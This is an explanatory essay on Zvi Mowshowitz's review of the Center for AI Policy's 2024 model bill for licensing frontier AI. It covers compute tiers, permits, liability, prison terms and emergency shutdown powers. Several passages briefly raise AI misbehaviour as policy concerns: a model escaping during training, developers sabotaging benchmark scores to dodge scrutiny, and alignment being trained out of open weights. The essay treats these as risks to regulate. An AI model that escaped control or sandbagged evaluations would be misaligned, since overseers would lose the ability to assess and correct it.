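# Zvi Mowshowitz's 2024 review of the Center for AI Policy's model AI bill

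## The bill, its authors' case for it, and the review

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA) was a proposed federal law that would have required American developers to get government permits to train and release the most capable AI systems. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington, DC, published the text on 9 April 2024. A day later Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter called *Don't Worry About the Vase*, posted a section-by-section review titled *RTFB: On the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*. "RTFB" adapts "RTFM", programmers' rude advice to read the manual before asking for help, and means that people should read a bill before judging it.

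The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) published a model bill, which is draft legislation that an outside group writes for legislators to adopt or borrow from. A model bill has no legal standing until a member of Congress introduces it, and the 2024 bill had no sponsor when it came out. On the web page with the bill's text, *Model Legislation* (2024), CAIP said it hoped congressional offices would use "part or all" of it and offered to help adapt portions to different needs. The bill was a starting point for negotiation, and such proposals usually ask for more than their drafters expect to get.

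### Where the bill came from

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) launched in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. That August, it told possible donors and recruits that its focus was building "stop button for AI" capacity in the US government, meaning the ability to monitor advanced AI development and shut it down in a clear emergency. It wrote that many other groups in the field were developing ideas and gaining influence for later. CAIP instead wanted to draft legislation and lobby for it immediately, and to tell policymakers openly that its motive was the risk of human extinction.

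CAIP concentrated on Congress. Jason Green-Lowe later explained that a new president can cancel an executive order and the federal government can overrule a state, but Congress very rarely repeals its own laws. Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had litigated product safety cases, joined as legislative director, led the writing and editing of the bill, and was executive director by the time it came out. CAIP got most of its money from individual donors, and its seed funding came through an organisation sponsored by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer at Skype. It took no money from companies that design or build AI.

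The August 2023 introduction already outlined much of the bill, including hardware monitoring, licensing for advanced systems, strict liability for extreme harms and emergency shutdown powers. A version of the full text was online by 11 March 2024, on the Center for AI Policy's page *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024). There CAIP matched the bill to "Line of Effort 4" in a 284-page action plan by the company Gladstone AI, but said it did not necessarily agree with every suggestion in the plan. The bill's main elements had been public for half a year by then, so CAIP seems to have been aligning itself with the plan rather than borrowing from it. By the April release, Green-Lowe said, CAIP had held around 80 meetings on Capitol Hill about the bill.

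### What it would have done

Mowshowitz gives the fullest account of the provisions, and CAIP's announcement broadly agrees with it. The bill centred on a new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration (the Administration), led by an Administrator whom the President would appoint and the Senate would confirm. The agency would sort AI systems into four tiers of concern. The initial sorting relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which is a crude proxy for what the model can do. The threshold for leaving the bottom tier was 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

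| Tier | Which systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low-concern | No capabilities likely to pose major security risks; at first, anything under 10²⁴ FLOP in its final training run | Nothing |
| Medium-concern | A small chance of acquiring such a capability; at first, anything at or above 10²⁴ FLOP that fits no higher tier | Register the training plan in advance, test every month, and stop and report if the system scores 80% on any of a list of benchmarks |
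| High-concern | At least one capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
| Extremely high-concern | A definition to follow within 12 months of passage | Meet further deployment requirements, due within 30 months |

The "major security risks" include bioweapons, cyberattacks and fully autonomous artificial agents.

Most of the bill's rules would apply to the high-concern tier. A developer would need separate permits for hardware, training, possessing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which are needed to run it) and deployment. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run or alter the models, would get no blanket exemption, though the Administration would have to consider their benefits along with their risks. The government would also track high-performance AI hardware.

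Besides requiring permits, the bill would hold developers strictly liable, meaning responsible for harm without proof of fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so a court could make any one of several responsible parties pay all the damages. A private right of action would let injured people sue under the statute without waiting for the government to do so. Some violations, such as training a system after the Administration had refused a permit, would be felonies with sentences of 10 to 25 years. The President could declare an AI emergency for up to a year and use it to suspend permits, seize model weights or impose a general moratorium. The bill would also give whistleblowers legal protection.

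### The case for it

CAIP's argument starts from a forecast that Thomas Larsen (2023), then its executive director, gave the National AI Advisory Committee, a federal advisory body, in October 2023. He said there was a significant chance that AI systems would threaten national security within 3 to 10 years. As evidence, he mostly cited the growing scale of AI training, where the compute behind advanced models had been increasing about 4.2-fold a year. Large training runs cost $100 million, and some projects were already planning for $1 billion. Larsen said catastrophe could result if people used AI to develop biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, or if a system pursued objectives contrary to its designers' intentions, which researchers call misalignment. He noted that many experts regard aligning smarter-than-human systems as an unsolved problem.

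CAIP argues that AI companies have too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe on their own, even though they would presumably prefer not to cause one. When the group announced its *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Green-Lowe said that private AI companies "lack the right incentives to address this risk fully", and that leading developers had acknowledged as much. The reasoning is familiar from pollution. A developer collects the profits from a more capable system, bears only part of the harm if something goes badly wrong, and loses ground to rivals if it slows down to check.

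Larsen had also considered the alternative of voluntary standards, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company sets out safeguards for increasingly capable models. He wrote that not everyone would adopt such standards, and that they might be too weak because companies have a financial incentive to keep scaling even when the risks are severe. In May 2025, Green-Lowe added that a single holdout could release a recklessly unsafe system, and that companies that do sign up can break their word. He said OpenAI, for example, had reneged on a promise to devote 20% of its compute to safety research and had faced no financial consequences. This is probably CAIP's best argument, since it holds even if most developers are careful, but it supports binding rules in general rather than permits specifically.

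Two further arguments appeared only in 2025, so they were not available to reviewers in April 2024. The first is that no federal law requires safety testing. When the Center for AI Policy (2025) announced a revised bill, Green-Lowe said that under current law companies could deploy any AI model "regardless of the danger it creates for public safety". This slightly overstates the gap, because ordinary negligence law still applies, but a lawsuit comes only after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a pandemic. The gap had also widened since the first bill, because in January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government.

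Green-Lowe also argued that Congress might act on catastrophic AI risk only after a disaster, as it passed the PATRIOT Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. Someone would then need a worked-out plan and the political connections to get it heard. He thought the AI safety movement had arguably wasted one such opening already. In spring 2023, warnings from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Sam Altman alarmed Congress, but the movement had no concrete policy to offer. The case for the emergency powers is similar. Unless Congress sets out legal authority in advance, officials might hesitate too long over a rogue system, or overreact to a marginal threat by nationalising all advanced AI.

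In August 2023 CAIP hoped to pass legislation in the window then open, but by 2025 it was preparing for a window that might not open for years. The readiness argument is still reasonable, so a bill without a sponsor isn't automatically a failure. But the PATRIOT Act is an awkward precedent to choose, because its critics object that it gave the government broad powers and was passed in a hurry after a shock.

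One reader, who admitted to not having read the bill, commented on the copy of *RTFB* on the web forum LessWrong to ask where the plan for diplomacy was, since countries with no such law could build the dangerous systems themselves. CAIP had considered this problem. Larsen's 2023 comment paired licensing with international agreements and controls on chip exports, and Green-Lowe argued in 2025 that domestic rules would make a treaty easier to negotiate and that tighter security at American companies would slow the flow of technology to China. The claim about security seems plausible. Whether domestic rules would make a treaty easier depends on how other governments would respond, which nobody knows.

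### How Mowshowitz read it

Mowshowitz found the bill through a hostile reaction from Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who had called it an "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint means making people get official permission before they speak, rather than punishing unlawful speech afterwards. American courts are very suspicious of it.

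Mowshowitz replied mostly with a joke about how easily he had guessed Duffield's employer, but he also had a serious complaint. He wanted critics to tell him that one bill would get laughed out of court, that another was unconstitutional in theory but doubtful in practice, and that a third was legal but wouldn't work, ideally with probabilities attached. Instead he saw "people who cry wolf all the time". He granted that somebody needs to play that role and that such critics often point to real issues.

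That may be a fair complaint about critics in general, but it doesn't answer Duffield, and the review never considers the prior restraint question on its merits. The answer depends largely on whether requiring a permit to train or deploy a model restrains speech at all. The First Amendment likely protects the algorithms but not the weights. Even if it does cover the development of language models, courts accept some approval schemes as administrative prior restraints, and a permit system for AI could well be one of them. Duffield therefore raised a real legal question, and "abjectly" implies far more certainty about the answer than the law supports.

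Mowshowitz went through the text point by point, giving each provision's section number, a quotation or paraphrase, and his reaction. He also looked for other readers. Only Jules Robins took up his request on Twitter, and an acquaintance who works on political causes outside AI read the bill without hearing Mowshowitz's opinion first.

Mowshowitz's post tells people to read the bill, but his own reading had some gaps. He skipped what he presumed was boilerplate, said so, and asked readers to alert him to anything he had missed. He had Google's Gemini chatbot summarise sections 5 and 6, on the agency's power to make rules. Gemini's summary described the rulemaking authority as unusually flexible but also cited congressional review as a sign of balance, although Section 6 contained special terms for the Congressional Review Act, the law that delays major agency rules and lets Congress cancel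 rules by joint resolution. He also passed over the severability clause, which settles what happens to the rest of the law if a court strikes down part of it.

None of these provisions was boilerplate. Another commenter on the LessWrong copy of *RTFB* called the rulemaking procedures "novel and extremely unusual" because the agency could tighten its rules almost at will but would have to make formal findings before loosening them. Mowshowitz examined the severability clause and the Congressional Review Act terms at length in the same post, but only after critics of the bill had pointed to them.

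## Mowshowitz's verdict and his reading of the permit system

Mowshowitz called the 2024 bill "a serious, thoughtful model bill" but doubted that Congress would be wise to pass it without improvements and compromises. He reduced the text to eleven core ideas and gave a view on each.

| | Core idea | Mowshowitz's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor AI hardware, frontier training runs, the handling of model weights, and deployment | Strongly agrees |
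| 2 | Begin at set capability thresholds and monitor more closely as systems pass higher ones | Strongly agrees |
| 3 | Require precautions and a permit once models are dangerous enough | Strongly agrees |
| 4 | Raise the requirements with capability, and stop where nobody knows how to proceed safely | Strongly agrees |
| 5 | Adjust the rules periodically and keep them flexible | Strongly agrees |
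| 6 | Punish open and knowing defiance as a crime | Strongly agrees |
| 7 | Leave these decisions to an agency with broad discretion | Less confident, but knows of nothing better |
| 8 | Let the President stop AI activity in an emergency | Less confident, but knows of nothing better |
| 9 | Impose strict civil liability for harm | Agrees, at the right "price" |
| 10 | Protect whistleblowers | Strongly agrees |
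| 11 | Create a new agency instead of using an existing one | Open question |

By "price" Mowshowitz means how strict an agreed rule is and how burdensome it is to follow. He thought CAIP's price was perhaps too high too soon, and that CAIP had often avoided naming one by leaving the details to the agency. But he called the seven ideas he strongly backed the core of "any sane regulatory regime", and they include permits and a point at which development must stop, so he wants a permit system even though he criticizes this one. Most of his objections to it arise because he strongly supports flexible rules but is unsure about the agency discretion they need.

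### Where the thresholds fall

Mowshowitz thought the line between the low-concern and medium-concern tiers should have been higher than 10²⁴ FLOP, though he didn't propose a figure. A standard rule of thumb makes this easy to check:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Meta trained Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the threshold. Llama 3 70B is the same size but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than six times the threshold. Meta released it nine days after CAIP published the bill.

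The 10²⁴ FLOP threshold for medium-concern AI was low enough for a start-up to reach, since a training run of that size cost very roughly $2 million at 2024 chip rental prices. But the requirements were light, as a medium-concern developer only had to register its plan and test every month. Mowshowitz objected mildly to the registration form. He found it weird that developers would have to supply final benchmark scores before training began and declare a "purpose" for the AI.

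The 80% benchmark rule could have done more harm, because it would halt training and move a system into the high-concern tier. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had already seen how quickly such a threshold becomes outdated. In online comments on its August 2023 introduction, CAIP defended a licensing threshold of 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which it had picked because Llama 2, then the best open model, scored 68.9%. Commenters replied that dozens of modified versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70%, and one called them "laughably far from threats". CAIP also dropped a criterion based on the amount of training data after critics pointed out that it would cover nearly every recent language model.

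A CAIP staff member said in the same thread that the threshold was "deliberately set well before catastrophe" because it marked the models the government could reject, most of which it would not restrict. One commenter replied that an agency with authority over thousands of harmless models would either scrutinise them all and make itself hated, or approve everything. The staff member said CAIP planned to add lower tiers with reporting but no licensing, and the 2024 bill included them. That answers much of the objection, provided the benchmarks don't place harmless models in a higher tier.

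The much higher thresholds set elsewhere support Mowshowitz's complaint. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10²⁶ FLOP for its main reporting rule, a hundred times CAIP's figure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act later adopted the same number. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), the New York measure also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. The state laws are a fair comparison because their duties are light too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks.

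Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date, though. As chips get cheaper, more ordinary models exceed it. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and drafters of its code of practice said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that this threshold may have been appropriate when it covered only a handful of models. Better algorithms also make models below the threshold more capable. A commenter in the 2023 thread calculated that if algorithms double in efficiency every year, 10²⁴ FLOP will do in ten years what 10²⁷ does now, since 2¹⁰ is about a thousand.

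The bill required the Administrator to review the high-concern thresholds by 1 September each year and fix any that were not "adequate". Mowshowitz wanted the test to be "adequate and necessary", so that the Administrator would also have to relax any threshold that no longer made sense.

Compute thresholds also work only if the government can detect large training runs. Jules Robins, the reader who had answered Mowshowitz's request on Twitter, pointed to a recent Google paper suggesting that developers could train a frontier model across scattered computers, without gathering specialised chips in one place. Mowshowitz shared the worry but expected such training to stay inefficient, and hard to scale to dangerous models, for some time, and he thought regulators should go ahead anyway.

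The bill gave no number for its top tier, "extremely high-concern" systems, and left the definition to the agency. The agency would have to consider, among other things, whether the system's architecture is fundamentally safe, whether its developers have mathematical proof that it is robustly aligned, and whether it is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction or to replicate on its own. Mowshowitz answered no to every item, though he allowed that new research might change the answers on architecture and proof. He read the tier as a polite ban on systems nobody knows how to make safe, and he supported the ban. But he objected that CAIP had not included even a provisional definition, so the line could end up far too high or far too low. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had similar gaps in their safety frameworks.

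### Four permits and a fast track

Each of the four permits for high-concern systems would be narrow:

- A hardware permit would cover one particular collection of chips, and substantial additions would need a new application.
- A training permit would cover one system, with its features declared in advance.
- A weights permit would allow possession of one set of weights.
- A deployment permit would cover the final version of a model and a specific set of users.

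Most industries with licensing concentrate on the last stage, deployment. The 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation* compares a deployment licence for AI to the approvals governments already require in drug manufacturing and air travel, but warns that it may not be enough for models that could cause large-scale harm, and suggests licensing development as well. The paper would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) later proposed something narrower. It described its 2025 bill as relying on private audits, federal review and permits for deployment.

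Mowshowitz accepted that each stage has its own risks, but he worried about how many applications ordinary business would require. If a company got all four permits, then enlarged its data centre, added an undeclared feature and opened the product to a new group of users, it could easily have made seven applications for one model. The bill also left "feature" vague. When he asked Gemini to interpret the clause, its tentative answer was that a button for clearing the chat history might count, while an improvement in the model's speed or efficiency would not, even though such an improvement matters more for safety. The drafting clearly needed work, although a chatbot's answer is weak evidence of what a court would decide.

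To reduce needless paperwork, the bill offered a fast-track form of less than two pages. It listed self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators among the systems that should qualify. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, left this out when he wrote in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that the agency would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill explicitly exempts weather models. Green-Lowe was closer to the truth, although developers of weather models would still have to file the short form.

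Mowshowitz had a different objection to the fast track, which was that it sorted systems by what developers meant to use them for, when the danger depends on what they can do. He thought an image generator could do scary things, and he asked how anyone would know that people used a system only as its developer claimed. Robins saw the same loophole. A developer with a narrow goal could end up training a very broad model, since the best way to predict supply and demand, for instance, might be to forecast the future of the whole planet. Mowshowitz wasn't sure the loophole would save a developer much, and thought the EU's law was much worse on this point. He preferred an easy waiver for anyone who could show that a project creates no new dangers, which seems better than a list of uses.

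### Scores, reputation and discretion

The agency would score applications outside the fast track. The bill's rubrics listed what to consider, and the agency had to decide how to score each item and what an applicant needed for approval. For hardware, the rubrics covered knowing who the customers are, cybersecurity and physical theft. For training, they included the system's maximum intended capabilities, a theory predicting how those capabilities would develop, a plan to halt if the theory proved wrong, a fixed compute budget and protection against the model escaping during training. Mowshowitz welcomed ("Yes, please") the agency's power to also demand outside audits, limits on compute, or insurance.

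Mowshowitz thought the rubrics were a great start and was impressed that CAIP had even covered escape during training, but he disliked the use of points. He didn't want an official to issue a permit because a system ticked seven boxes out of ten, and he wanted many more of the items to be firm requirements. If approval took 70 points out of 100, for example, a company with excellent insurance and reporting plans might pass with no working method of shutting its system down. The agency could prevent this by setting a minimum for each item, but he found nothing in the bill that required it to. A developer would also have to spend heavily on a system without knowing what would get it approved.

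Mowshowitz worried most about one scoring factor, under which the agency would weigh an applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans, along with its demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities. He took this to mean that a company could follow the rules and still be refused a permit because it had annoyed officials. He wrote that the clause could be a prelude to denying Elon Musk a permit or to locking out newcomers. A new company would be at a disadvantage even if every official acted in good faith, because it has no forecasting record. Under the bill, senior staff could not own AI stocks, could not have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. Those rules guard against bribery and revolving doors but would do little to stop officials from acting on political grudges.

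Mowshowitz did not think clearer rules would fully solve the problem. Whenever he examined a set of technical requirements, he concluded that it could at best work if companies respected its spirit, because a determined lab with good lawyers could comply with the wording and still defeat the purpose. Rules would have to be much stricter for everyone if officials could never consider whether a lab was acting in bad faith, but letting them consider it gives them the power to pick winners. Mowshowitz said the bill's answer made him uncomfortable and required too much trust, but he offered only a partial alternative, with more hard requirements and less scoring.

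Events in 2026 make his worry look realistic but weaken it as an argument against a permit law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier model releases on "unspecified criteria". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argued that the administration's unpublished framework for such models was voluntary in name only. Officials apparently gained this discretion without a law like the one CAIP proposed. A company refused a permit under the 2024 bill would at least have had published rubrics, a deadline and a right of appeal.

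### Open weights

Mowshowitz disagreed most sharply with the drafters over open-weight models, where he thought they were too soft. The bill required the agency to weigh the benefits of open development fairly against its risks, to make "no automatic determinations", and to charge open-source applicants no fee. He thought the promise of fair consideration was empty because the deployment rubrics already determined the outcome.

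Mowshowitz counted eight criteria, and an open-weight developer would score zero on four of them: tracing how people use the model, keeping it out of countries without adequate AI safety laws, preventing later changes that make it riskier, and monitoring it with the ability to shut it down. Each of these requires control over copies of the model, which the developer gives up by publishing the weights. The developer would also fail a fifth, evidence that the system is robustly aligned, since anyone with the weights can train the alignment out. The other three concern how dangerous the model itself is: whether it could speed up AI progress, survive and spread on its own, or help cause a catastrophe. He concluded that if the law was serious, publishing the weights of a high-concern model "must be illegal, period".

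Mowshowitz wrote that the rubrics are bad "if and only if" there is no importantly large risk, and that anyone who thinks the catastrophic risk from future systems is small should oppose every version of the bill. Many defenders of open weights do think the risk is small. In the thread under the Center for AI Policy's 2023 introduction, one said he had yet to read a story of a language model taking over that made sense to him, and another objected to government control over models "that we know are not a risk". Mowshowitz found such arguments deeply unconvincing. He added that no open-weights advocate had shown him even the start of a plan for meeting the bill's aims without its restrictions. The thread contained a few hints of such a plan. A commenter who did worry about runaway AI listed an ecosystem of open-source watchdog systems among the possible defences, while admitting that every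 option on the list had major gaps.

Even if the risk is large, scoring zero on five of the eight criteria does not quite amount to a ban. Mowshowitz had complained that nobody could tell what score would earn a permit, and if he was right, nobody could be sure that good marks on the other three would fail. The high-concern tier also included systems that were merely near the frontier and had no known dangerous capability, and some of those might do well on the last three criteria. CAIP's own reasoning helps such applicants a little, since a staff member argued in 2023 that there was little point in regulating models weaker than Llama 2 when people could simply use Llama 2. The same argument applies to a new open model no stronger than one already in circulation. But Mowshowitz's conclusion that the system amounts to a ban does follow for a model that can do something new and dangerous, because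 nobody can recall published weights.

Chilson and Green-Lowe also argued about this part of the bill. In Reason, Chilson wrote that open-source projects would have to verify and track the identities of all their users. Green-Lowe called this false and cited the fee exemption and the fairness clause, but neither provision is about identifying users. Chilson did overstate the rule. According to Mowshowitz, knowing customers' real identities was a scoring factor for a weights permit, so a project that couldn't do it would lose points without automatically breaking the law.

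### Judges and appeals

The Administrator would appoint human "AI Judges". A randomly chosen panel of three would review each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators, and could approve it, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. A refused company could appeal to a fixed board, which could review the application afresh, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz disliked the random selection and thought the drafters worried too little about the agency missing its deadline.

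His main objection was that the appeals give a company several chances to overturn a refusal, when the worst mistake would be to approve a dangerous system. Criminal courts give defendants repeated protections because their worst mistake is convicting an innocent person. As an illustration, if each of three independent reviews wrongly approved a dangerous system 5% of the time, and the company appealed every refusal, its chance of eventually getting a permit would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Real reviews would not be independent, since the board and the courts would see much of the same evidence, so with the same 5% error rate the chance would be between 5% and 14%.

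Mowshowitz suggested easier hurdles with fewer attempts. The drafters could also have kept the appeals and made each stage stricter. In the illustration, cutting the error rate at each review to about 1.7% brings the total back to 5%. But stricter reviews would also refuse more safe systems, the mistake appeals are supposed to correct.

Robins read the same structure more favourably and thought it leaned towards refusing permits. Robins particularly liked that a second agency official would have legal standing to contest decisions by a head who wasn't cautious enough. This partly answers Mowshowitz, because that official could also challenge a wrongful approval. But Robins noted that confidentiality rules could block the Deputy Administrator for Public Interest, who seems meant for this job, and that some penalties were light for violations that might prove pivotal.

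Mowshowitz would have been "thrilled" with something like the bill, but expected it to depend heavily on having top officials who embraced its purpose. Much of it needed further research and rulemaking before it could work. He accepted that its powers could lead to overreach, but doubted that anyone could design a framework for such uncertain risks without that danger.

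## Liability, penalties and government power: Mowshowitz and the critics

Neil Chilson made the fullest case against the 2024 bill. On Twitter, he called it "the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read in his career. In Reason, he wrote that companies would need permission before they developed software, and that the agency could attach arbitrary conditions or halt the research if a model proved too competent. A registry would cover all high-performance AI hardware, and anyone who bought, gave away or transported a single covered chip without the right form would commit a crime. The agency could tighten its rules more easily than it could loosen them, and would fund itself through fines and fees. In an emergency, it could seize and destroy hardware and software, with guards "physically removing any unauthorized persons". Its own employees could face prosecution if they wilfully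 refused to do their duties.

Chilson blamed a faction of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. He said its members value future lives so highly that they will accept almost any sacrifice to reduce a risk of extinction, however unlikely. CAIP instead based its case to the government on near-term threats to national security, which would worry even people who give no special weight to future generations. But Chilson's points about the bill's text don't depend on his account of the motives behind it.

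In his letter to the editor, Green-Lowe called the article "deeply misleading" but disputed only what it said about the treatment of weather models, the burden on open-source projects, and the length of an emergency shutdown. He did not answer Chilson's stronger complaints, which concerned the registry, the funding, the rulemaking, and the limits on courts.

The complaint about funding is half right. Fees are an ordinary way to pay for a regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it oversees, although Congress still decides how much it may spend. Fines are more worrying, because an agency that keeps them gains by finding violations. Mowshowitz noted that the bill gave no figure for application fees and said that any fee large enough to matter would be outrageous. But very low fees would make the agency depend more on fines, unless Congress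 paid the difference. He also asked the drafters to say which hardware the registry covered. Without that definition, it is unclear whether the rule would affect only data centres or also people with a powerful home computer.

### Civil liability

Besides strict liability, the bill imposed a duty of care on developers, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, so injured people could also sue over carelessness. The government could sue too, and courts could award punitive damages, which punish the defendant, on top of compensation. A developer could not avoid liability by arguing that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen the misalignment. The bill made an exception for "bona fide error", which in American consumer law usually protects a company that made an honest mistake despite having sensible procedures to prevent it.

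Joint and several liability matters most when some of the responsible parties can't pay. Suppose criminals alter a company's model and use it to cause $100 million of damage, and a court finds the company 10% responsible. If each party owed only its own share, the company would pay $10 million. Under the bill, the victims could collect the whole $100 million from the company, which would then have to pursue the criminals for their $90 million share.

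Mowshowitz supported strict liability in principle but thought the bill set liability "maximally high, at least within the range of sanity". He said he was no legal expert, but he sensed that the provision probably went too far, as he noted model bills usually do, and recommended compromise. He had less sympathy for developers who might argue that misalignment was unforeseeable, since he thought anyone who didn't foresee it should not be building such systems.

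Strict liability gives a developer a reason to reduce risks even where a court could not identify a careless act. That incentive is weakest for the disasters CAIP cared about most, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of harm:

expected harm = $1 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $1 billion

expected loss to the company = $10 billion ÷ 1,000 = $10 million

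Liability gives this company a reason to spend up to $10 million on removing a risk that costs everyone else a hundred times as much. Compulsory insurance, which the agency could require as a condition of a permit, would help somewhat, but insurers can run out of money too. So strict liability can't replace permits, and raising damages further would do little about the largest risks. High damages mostly affect smaller harms that companies can afford to pay for, and Mowshowitz's call for compromise makes the most sense for those harms.

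One compromise is to apply the harshest rule only to the worst harms. CAIP's August 2023 outline reserved strict liability for extreme harms, but Mowshowitz's account of the 2024 bill mentions no such limit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model state bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, restores the limit by imposing strict liability for catastrophic harms. It treats frontier AI development as an ultra-hazardous activity, a category courts have traditionally applied to activities such as blasting with explosives. The institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would separately authorise joint and several liability, and lists factors for judging whether a model is defective. Splitting the rules this way seems better than applying every form of liability at once.

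### Criminal penalties

Mowshowitz was more comfortable with the prison sentences. He asked whether they had to be so severe and agreed that an engineer who disregarded a permit's conditions would often not deserve ten years in prison. But he emphasised that the felonies mostly required knowing or open defiance, which the government would have to prove, and he guessed that nobody would fear jail without deserving it.

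| Felony: 10 to 25 years | Misdemeanour: 6 months to a year, plus fines |
|---|---|
| Ignoring an emergency order | Using or improving a frontier model without a permit |
| Training a system after the agency refuses a permit | Recklessness about the requirements that leads to a failure |
| Knowingly violating the conditions of a permit | Knowingly submitting an incomplete or misleading application |
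| Knowingly lying on an application, or fraudulently promising precautions | Sabotaging a benchmark score to reduce scrutiny |

CAIP's sentencing range for felonies started at ten years, which was severe by federal standards. Lying to a federal agency normally carries a maximum of five years. Under the Atomic Energy Act, someone who wilfully operates a nuclear reactor without a licence faces up to ten years, or more if they meant to harm the United States or help another country.

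Mowshowitz's main objection was that the bill would punish training without a permit far more harshly if the developer had applied for one and been refused. That developer would face at least ten years in prison, while one who never applied would face at most one. A company that expected a refusal and planned to train anyway would therefore do better not to apply, and the agency would never hear about the project it most needed to see. Some leniency makes sense because a developer might not realise that its system had become high-concern, and Mowshowitz accepted that using an unpermitted model was different from improving one. The bill could have handled those cases by making it a felony to *knowingly* train without a permit. The Atomic Energy Act avoids the problem because its penalty for running an unlicensed reactor doesn't depend on whether the operator applied.

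Mowshowitz also thought sabotaging a benchmark had to be a felony, because it amounts to lying on an application or worse. This seems right, as the bill used benchmark scores to determine which systems needed permits.

### Emergency powers

Chilson called the emergency powers "dictatorial". They included suspending permits, seizing weights and imposing a moratorium. Mowshowitz reported that the Administrator could also take any other action consistent with the law that he or she thought necessary against an imminent major security risk. Chilson added that the agency could conscript the FBI and federal marshals.

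Mowshowitz defended the powers by asking what critics would want instead, and whether a president who decides that an AI system poses an imminent and existential threat should ask Congress to pass a law. He hated states of emergency and accepted that governments will invent emergencies to break the law. But he argued that presidents already have this power in practice, and said he would hate it more if they used it anyway under another name. He relied on elections for democratic control.

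The argument for having some emergency power is strong, but Mowshowitz's claim that it already exists is weaker. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A president who seized a company's model weights without such authority might also lose in court, which is a good reason to pass a statute. Elections are also a weak check, because a one-year emergency could begin and end between them. The expiry date in CAIP's bill is a stronger check, because Congress would have to approve anything beyond the first year. A president can renew an ordinary national emergency every year without asking Congress, and the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 lasted for decades.

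The accounts of how long a shutdown could last conflict:

- Mowshowitz wrote that the President could declare an emergency for up to a year.
- Chilson wrote that the Administrator could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months "on his own authority".
- Green-Lowe wrote that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval.

Mowshowitz and Green-Lowe could both be right, since Mowshowitz was describing the President's declaration and Green-Lowe was describing what happens without the President. Chilson and Green-Lowe contradict each other, and neither cited a clause. Perhaps an Administrator's order could run for six months but would end after two unless the President approved it. In that case Chilson gave the six-month limit correctly but left out the condition. Green-Lowe led the drafting, so his version is more likely to be correct, although he was defending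 his own bill.

Members of Congress have since proposed similar powers with tighter limits. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a July 2026 summary (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order would need a written finding and expire after 90. The same month, a Democrat and a Republican introduced a bill to let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). Short orders would let the government act as quickly as Mowshowitz wanted, so CAIP's one-year term looks longer than it needed to be.

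### The rulemaking clauses

Mowshowitz complained about Chilson's rhetoric, including his claim that the drafters wanted to "regulate math", but credited him for quoting the text he objected to most. This was part of Section 6, on how the agency would make rules, which Chilson called an attempt to "route around any potential checks from Congress or the courts". Mowshowitz had left that section to Gemini, so he then read the passage himself, clause by clause.

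Under the Congressional Review Act, a major rule normally can't take effect until at least 60 days after Congress receives it. CAIP's bill let the Administrator waive the delay when necessary to reduce or contain a major security risk. Mowshowitz thought this reasonable because Congress could still cancel the rule afterwards. He was right about that, and Chilson was wrong to write in Reason that the bill would exempt the Administrator from the Act. Under 5 U.S.C. 801(c), only the President can make this kind of determination, by executive order, on grounds such as national security or an imminent threat to health or safety, but the bill would have given the decision to the head of the agency that wrote the rule. Agencies already have a narrower exception, in section 808, for rules where they have good cause to skip public comment.

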